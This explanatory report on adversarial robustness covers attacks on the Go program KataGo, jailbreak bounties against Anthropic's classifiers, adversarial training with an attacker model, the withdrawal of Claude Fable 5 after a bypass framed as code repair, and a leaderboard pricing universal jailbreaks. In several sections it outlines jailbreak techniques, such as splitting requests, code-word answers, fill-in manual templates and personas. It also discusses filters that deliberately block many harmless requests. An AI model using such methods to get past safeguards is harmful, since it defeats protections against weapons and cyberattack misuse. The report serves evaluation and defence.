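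The researchers then trained another attacker against the protected version, and this attacker found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed high until one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of games, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move, well above what it needs to beat the best humans. Both attackers were otherwise weak and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

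In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as its original training. It won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, still using a ring but building it slightly differently.

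### Three defenses, then new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. The first was the KataGo developers' continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating defense and attack. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer. Some people suspected that KataGo's convolutional network was bad at judging large rings because it builds up its view of the board from small patches.

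The table also includes the 2022 experiments' rule against early passing. Win rates in different rows aren't directly comparable because the amount of search varied.

| Defense | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move against the new attacker | New attacker's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 | 14% |
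| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% (ring) | 4,096 | not given |
| Same | 0% | 91% (gift) | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | a few percent | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
| Same | a few percent | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 | not given |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a position where a rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. Another retrained attacker used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, at 65,536 positions per move.

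The defenses therefore blocked the attacks that KataGo had trained on but not other attacks of the same kind. The size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it hardly matter to a human, and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them in the nine-round experiment.

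The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original ring attacker had won 97% against an undefended KataGo at that setting. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate in the table won 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. This kind of training gives real protection to a defender that can do a lot of search, but some attacks still succeed.

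In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) returned to the network's design. They alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the measured success of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. They tested the network on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, not against an attacker trained to beat it. Given the results in the table, a low win rate for an old attacker is weak evidence that a new one would also fail.

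### Filters trained from written rules

A Go program has to play a move, but a filter around a chatbot can refuse doubtful cases. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this, and they provide the best-documented evidence that hardening can work against attacks the developer hasn't seen.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two filters on harmless conversations and on text generated from a "constitution", a list of what to block and what to allow. The list might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. Programs translated and reworded them, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and generated further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. One filter checks the prompt, and the other rates the answer as the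 protected model writes it and can stop it partway.

Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total, and none succeeded. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not usable as a product.

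In February 2025 Anthropic held a week-long public challenge to get its model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could check the answers with an automatic grader, which real attackers don't have, and Anthropic left the model's filters unchanged all week.

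The two results are compatible. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,700 hours leaves room for a rate of up to one per 1,600 hours, and the public challenge produced one in 3,700. (The bound is only rough, because the hours are not independent trials.)

Sharma and colleagues also built a version that needs less compute and tested it on jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training data. The model refused more than 95% of them with the filters and 14% without. This is good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. But the researchers had prepared the prompts in advance, and they apparently used the same collection to set the filters' sensitivity, which would inflate the result somewhat.

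#### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two families of attack that further testing found against these filters. Some attacks split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through harmless text. Others got the model to answer in code words, so the output filter did not flag the answers. Two attacks that combined these methods made Claude Opus 4 much less capable, cutting its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

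The researchers gave a single "exchange" filter both the prompt and the answer, so that it could work out what the code words meant, instead of training on examples of these attacks. Later versions reduced the computation needed by running a lightweight check on every conversation and sending only suspicious ones to the full filter. In the final version, the lightweight check reads the model's internal activity.

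Paid testers attacked all four systems. The table shows how many high-risk vulnerabilities they found. An attack counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
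| Older filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost certainly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the older filters and the final version were equally vulnerable per query, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the final version's favor about one time in seven. Pooling the results for the three newer systems lowers that to about one in twenty. The questions and the bounty rules also changed between tests.

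Four of the attacks on the older filters were universal and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One universal attack on the exchange filter took 100 hours. Testers in the bounty program found no universal attacks on the two-stage version, but experts outside the program succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal attack on the final version in about 1,700 hours.

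Stronger automated attacks soon followed. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues presented what they believe is the first fully automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this method got past Anthropic's latest deployed biology filter in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. The test used only 25 harmful requests, and the attack requires considerable resources. The filters had made jailbreaking by hand laborious, but they did not stop a well-resourced attacker with a new method.

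### Learning from one example

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to limit the damage by reacting fast. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from one successful example each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained a filter on these and on harmless queries. The attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same six kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions. In one case, the examples used a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before.

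The trained filter blocked much of each attack family. When a language model instead wrote text-matching rules from the same examples, the rules worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the altered ones, so they were closer to a narrow fix.

However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, and no attacker got to study the updated filter and search for a way around it. The Go defenses also stopped existing attacks but failed once an attacker could train against them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents with an automated attacker, raises the same problem for filters that detect prompt injections. If a developer trains a detector on the attacks the automated attacker finds, the attacker repeats its search against the new detector.

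Like plan-then-execute systems, the most robust defenses in *AutoDojo* are designed to restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. Similarly, the rule against early passing in Go completely blocked one kind of attack, however the attacker varied it, but did not block other kinds.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the attack, and at least one attempt has to succeed first. That may be acceptable if an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, but not if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

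### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

OpenAI has applied the idea behind the nine-round Go experiment to language models on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, while a varied group of other models trained to resist it. Variety mattered because an attacker with only one opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. GPT-Red's training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent products.

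OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. To check whether the training generalized, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of the attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also left some kinds of task out of training, including software work by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the test. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in unfamiliar scenarios, with repeated tries, fewer than 4% succeeded. Prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 competition all failed.

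This is stronger evidence of generalization than a score on old attacks, since GPT-Red could adjust its attempts to GPT-5.6's replies. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and it supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. KataGo similarly beat the attacker it had just trained against most of the time but was still vulnerable to the next one. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would use an attacker trained against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help them train a stronger attacker.

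Protection can also vary between attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training a model against an attacker that learns reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable jailbreaks, from 45.0% to 7.2% for one and from 48.8% to 10.0% for the other. The success rate of a third method, GCG, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The researchers had designed the defense mainly for readable prompts.

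### The price in harmless requests

A filter gives each conversation a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, including unfamiliar ones, but it also blocks more harmless requests, which far outnumber harmful ones. If ten requests in a million are harmful, a filter that refuses 0.05% of the rest blocks about 500 harmless requests to catch those ten. At the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's first prototype, it would block about 440,000.

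A better filter can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, as the newer Constitutional Classifiers seem to have done. For any given filter, though, the developer has to choose how many false alarms to accept.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it chose to accept that its biology filter would block many harmless questions. The filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months while the company refined the filter. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

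For an August 2026 update to the filter, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new data. It reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in its tests. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

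Anthropic says it verified that the retrained filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests and blocks fewer harmless ones. That check measures how well the filter sorts requests, but Anthropic's announcement gives no attack success rate or red-teaming hours for the new version. Anthropic requires its filters to resist jailbreaks, so it may have tested the new version against attacks without publishing the results.

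The change could have made attacks easier. When the filter blocked nearly all biology, an attacker had to disguise a harmful request as something outside biology. Now it might be enough to make the request look like a doctor's question. The retrained filter could also be better at recognizing disguised requests, in which case the model may have lost little protection. We can't tell from attacks on the launch version whether attacks have become easier, because Anthropic has since retrained the filter and changed what it blocks.

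## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about pre-release testing?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak of its cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later it withdrew the model worldwide, after US officials learned of a way past those safeguards. Nothing in the public record suggests that either the test result or the reported bypass was false. The testers had mostly tried to make the model carry out long cyberattacks, whereas the bypass got it to find and repair flaws in code.

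### What testers tried before the release

Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Lawfare points out that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given any user the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5 users.

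The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), attributes the 1,000 hours to an external bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts. That is one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries. The participants were also attacking Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. The *System Card* describes several other tests:

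| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | none |
| AISI | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions; some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | five days to adapt an earlier attack | an exploit for a Firefox flaw; several simpler tasks |
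| 10a Labs | mostly Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | about 20 hours | none |
| Anthropic's attack program | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks (57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards) |

The private bounty adds little evidence of robustness. At the public bounty's success rate of two in 100,000, its 2,000 submissions had only a 4% chance of including a success. By the rule of three, the absence of successes is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15%, 75 times the public rate. Participants in the bounties also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after the classifiers blocked them, as Anthropic's own attack program could go back and a real attacker might.

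AISI came closest to finding a universal jailbreak. Within hours it had a technique that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Two days later the technique sometimes worked for several steps of an attack in which the model used tools, but it didn't work reliably for a whole attack. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

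Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on the definition. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that outside organizations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks", and it mentioned AISI's progress. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had found one and omitted both qualifications. AISI's technique might count as universal for single questions, but AISI's summary doesn't give the range of questions the technique covered.

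### From Amazon's report to the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found the bypass. Anthropic sent their paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when they presented the work as ordinary code repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

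Anthropic reports that the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This code may be the same output Moussouris describes, since a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House on Thursday, June 11, according to Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours…* (*Politico*, 2026). A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told *Politico* the administration had asked the company for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

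The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal in the morning without giving details and set a deadline only when the company resisted.

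At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the two models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. *How a warning from Amazon…* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first use of US export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

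The bypass may not have been the only reason for the export controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. We therefore can't confidently infer from the controls how serious officials thought the bypass was.

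### How serious was the bypass?

Officials had come to doubt that the safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

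This position was reasonable given what officials knew. Anthropic had described the safeguards as strong enough for a general release, and two days later Amazon reported getting past them with a simple change of wording. Nobody outside the company could quickly find out what else the technique would work on.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and mostly familiar. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It later tested GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, and each also found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. It asked eight models to reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all of them did, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

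Moussouris went further and denied that this was a bypass at all, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her to read the paper, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Other security professionals signed an open letter against the controls without having seen the paper. Moussouris's point about usefulness is convincing, but Fable 5 did the work after refusing a direct request for it, so the researchers had got past a safeguard, whether or not it should have covered such work.

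The comparison with weaker models supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. It shows that nobody needed Fable 5 to find these particular flaws, but it leaves open what the technique would have produced on code with flaws that only a stronger model can find or exploit.

Anthropic's own benchmarks show why the choice of code matters. When asked to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. When asked to build working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A bypass that gave access to help with building exploits would therefore be far more serious. Testers could check whether Amazon's technique does this by applying it to the Firefox tasks and seeing whether Fable 5's success rate stays near that of Opus 4.8 or rises towards that of Mythos 5. Anthropic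 doesn't mention such a comparison in its account of its tests.

A social media user known as Pliny posted an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* found no confirmed universal jailbreak. Screenshots are weak evidence of a jailbreak because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so an alarming reply may have come from the weaker model.

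### The safety margin

Fable 5 refused Amazon's first request because Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block a lot of harmless work. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and only requests above 70 could do real harm. If the developer blocks only requests above 70, an attacker can get a harmful request through by disguising it so that its score drops from 85 to 65. Blocking everything above 40 would still stop that disguised request. The same disguise could get a different request through by lowering its score from 55 to 35, but that request was probably harmless.

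A wide margin makes bypasses easier to find and less valuable to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch. Without one, the model might have answered Amazon's first request, and there would have been no bypass to report. Counting jailbreaks without considering what they unlock would penalize developers for being cautious.

But the developer also decides where the margin ends, and Anthropic put the Amazon bypass in its "minor" category. Anthropic's explanation of the classifiers lists finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, a step above the probably harmless requests in the margin. Code that demonstrates an exploit is arguably even closer to what the classifiers are meant to stop. The "minor" category allows for some ambiguous behavior, so the label is consistent, but an official could reasonably have called the same output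 more than minor.

### What the tests had and had not established

Testers who find no universal jailbreak still learn little about how many narrow ones exist. The *System Card* already listed several. Trajectory Labs had got Opus 4.8, behind safeguards like those of Fable 5, to exploit a Firefox flaw, a more worrying result than any in the public descriptions of Amazon's paper. Anyone who had read the *System Card* closely should have expected further narrow bypasses. The launch announcement was less informative, and CyberScoop noted on launch day that Anthropic had not specified in it whether testers had found partial jailbreaks.

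The bounties also used tasks unlike Amazon's. Participants had to get the model to exploit vulnerabilities, write ransomware or break into a target system, and some of these tasks took many steps. A technique that only got the model to repair code would not have completed these tasks, so it might have counted as a failure.

The classifiers seem better suited to long attacks. Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training data towards long tasks because those make widespread abuse possible, and 10a Labs found that they detected an attack once enough pieces of it appeared together. On one exploit-building benchmark, where no one was trying to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. A short request to repair code gives them much less to detect, which may be why a simple rewording worked on a system that had resisted far more elaborate attacks.

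The bounty also involved little testing compared with what users could do after a public release. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of roughly one per 333 hours of similar effort. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of just 100 million users spent an hour looking for jailbreaks, their effort would total 1,000 hours, as much as the whole bounty.

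The tests did support a more modest claim. Anthropic had written that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI partly succeeded after about two days, which is compatible with that expectation if only a complete long attack counts as breaking the safeguards, but harder to reconcile with it if answers to single questions count. Anthropic's attack program also did far worse against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, which is good evidence that the new safeguards improved on the old ones.

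### What caused the hardening?

Anthropic did most of the hardening before the release. In April, it had limited a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders until the company had safeguards strong enough for public use. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. They repeatedly retrained the classifiers on attacks that the company's own programs had generated.

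Internal testing therefore contributed directly to the safeguards. It is less clear that this testing was the reason for the extra staff, because Anthropic couldn't sell the model widely until it considered the safeguards adequate, and it already knew from capability tests how dangerous the model could be without them.

Pressure after release was the most likely cause of the new classifier of June 2026, and pre-release testing had little to do with it. Anthropic developed the classifier with the government while the controls were in force, to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Before the launch, Anthropic had promised quick updates if a universal jailbreak became public, but it regarded this bypass as narrow and the work as routine defense. If Sacks's account is right, Amodei had refused to fix the bypass. Without the controls, Anthropic might have made some change eventually, but it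 would probably not have accepted more blocked coding requests so soon.

It is less clear how much security the change added. Fable 5 passes each newly blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. For the examples in Amazon's paper, the user may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. The new classifier improves security only where Fable 5 would have done better than Opus 4.8, so its benefit depends on how well the technique works on harder code.

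The episode also led Anthropic to promise designated government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards, and to begin drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with other companies (discussed in the next section). But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

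### What the new classifier's score leaves unmeasured

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to the company, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean at least ten times fewer failures than a rate of 99%.)

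This score covers a known attack, like KataGo's results against the attackers it had trained on. It doesn't show how often the classifier stops a different rewording, or how long an expert who can study its responses would need to find one that gets through. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried or how it varied them. If the classifier missed 1% of attempts at random, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts.

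The score also doesn't measure how the fix affects legitimate users. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about blocking the reported technique but at least partly right about the effect on users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how much more often. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

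CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence of their strength, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But it was Anthropic that published the judgment, without an attack success rate or the number of hours CAISI spent testing. The judgment also covers the safeguards that Amazon bypassed, so "extraordinarily strong" cannot mean that no simple bypass exists.

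## What can a test report claim, and what should accompany it?

A test can support the claim that attackers with a stated level of access, skill, time and money did not succeed. Calling a model robust is a broader claim, because it also covers attackers who have yet to try. Suppose a developer reports that three specialists, who saw only the model's finished answers, each spent 40 hours and $5,000 on queries without getting the model to help with nerve agents. A school worried about curious pupils could rely on that result, but a government worried about a foreign weapons program could tell from the claim that the result was not enough.

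Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the whole test, not just the model. Testers who change the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model or the way they sample prompts can get a different rate from the same model. If a report leaves out any of these, readers can't interpret its figures.

### Putting a price on an attack

Testers who record an attacker's resources can also estimate what a successful attack requires. AISI measures this in hours of expert work, and others in dollars. Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails stops every attack. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. A developer can reach that goal even if successful attacks exist.

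The cost of an attack means little without an attacker's budget to compare it with. A cost of $14,000 would deter most hobbyists but no government. Attackers can also share the cost. If one person spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost per user is $14.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI published prices for four leading models in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from 67 parts, most adapted from public jailbreaks. Every attack uses one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request. One strategy shows the model a fictitious technical manual with gaps to fill in. An attack can also add a persona or an appeal to authority, encode the request, or send a fixed follow-up message after the first answer. The parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

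The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand. They tested these on requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that worked on half of the new ones were tried on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of a domain's full set.

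| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |

The technical report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The jailbreaks in the table were universal in at least one domain, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

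Even the biology result is uncertain, because a program judged the answers. When checked against human judgments on 600 answers, the program had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed 33% of every biology attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the universal threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the program identified ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is only weak evidence that their biology safeguards are strong.

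The results for Claude and GPT are better supported. The human reviewers checked a random sample of 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks, so the program missed none in that sample.

#### How the estimate works

The $58 is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5: the researchers spent about $3,700 on random attacks and found 63. A real attacker needs only one and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the others on 103 requests in total, enough to be fairly confident that an attack is universal.

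Suppose each query costs five cents and one candidate in five passes the first check. Testing a candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 queries, or $1.35. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker spends about $68 on average to find one. The researchers then raise the estimate if the successful attacks are near-duplicates. This step is debatable, because someone drawing attacks at random from the same collection can use a duplicate just as well as a new idea.

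By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in each of the four domains where the researchers found one, and a jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The launch post lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but that domain is the most expensive of the four by the second method. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence of the models' relative robustness than of what an attacker would pay.

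The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share of universal attacks is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this is a lower limit on the average cost. If the share were exactly 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding by the time they had spent $1,500.

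Grok 4.5 has the same $14,200 figure in biology because the figure depends on the size of the test. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it to about $142,000 with no change to the models.

#### Why a skilled attacker may pay less

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer assembled. An attacker with the same judgment would need to try one or two designs on average instead of 16. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so an attacker who tailored them could probably do better.

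The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. AISI's adaptive attackers found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, though they had access that ordinary attackers lack. Even so, "over $14,000" is clearly not the minimum cost of a universal jailbreak for such a model.

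The estimates are also too low because they cover only the price of queries, not the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, or the cost of replacing suspended accounts. Labor can be the largest expense. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, that time would cost more than $150,000.

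#### A minimum standard

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, developers should make sure that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets dangerous help from their models. The standard is more informative about weak models than strong ones, because a model that passes may still be insecure, while one that fails lacks protections that other companies already use in their products. A government agency could use it to rule out the weakest products before buying one.

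FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, which lets them fix the weaknesses. If they block only the listed techniques, repeating the test with those techniques will be less informative than the first test. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks over time.

Later tests of newer models use other measures. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 6.2% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against biological misuse. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. This figure measures single breaks rather than universal jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Neon would cost more to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

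### How bad is a jailbreak?

The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm it allows. During the dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic had no common scale for this, so Anthropic started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published after the model's return covers cybersecurity jailbreaks and scores them on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
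- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

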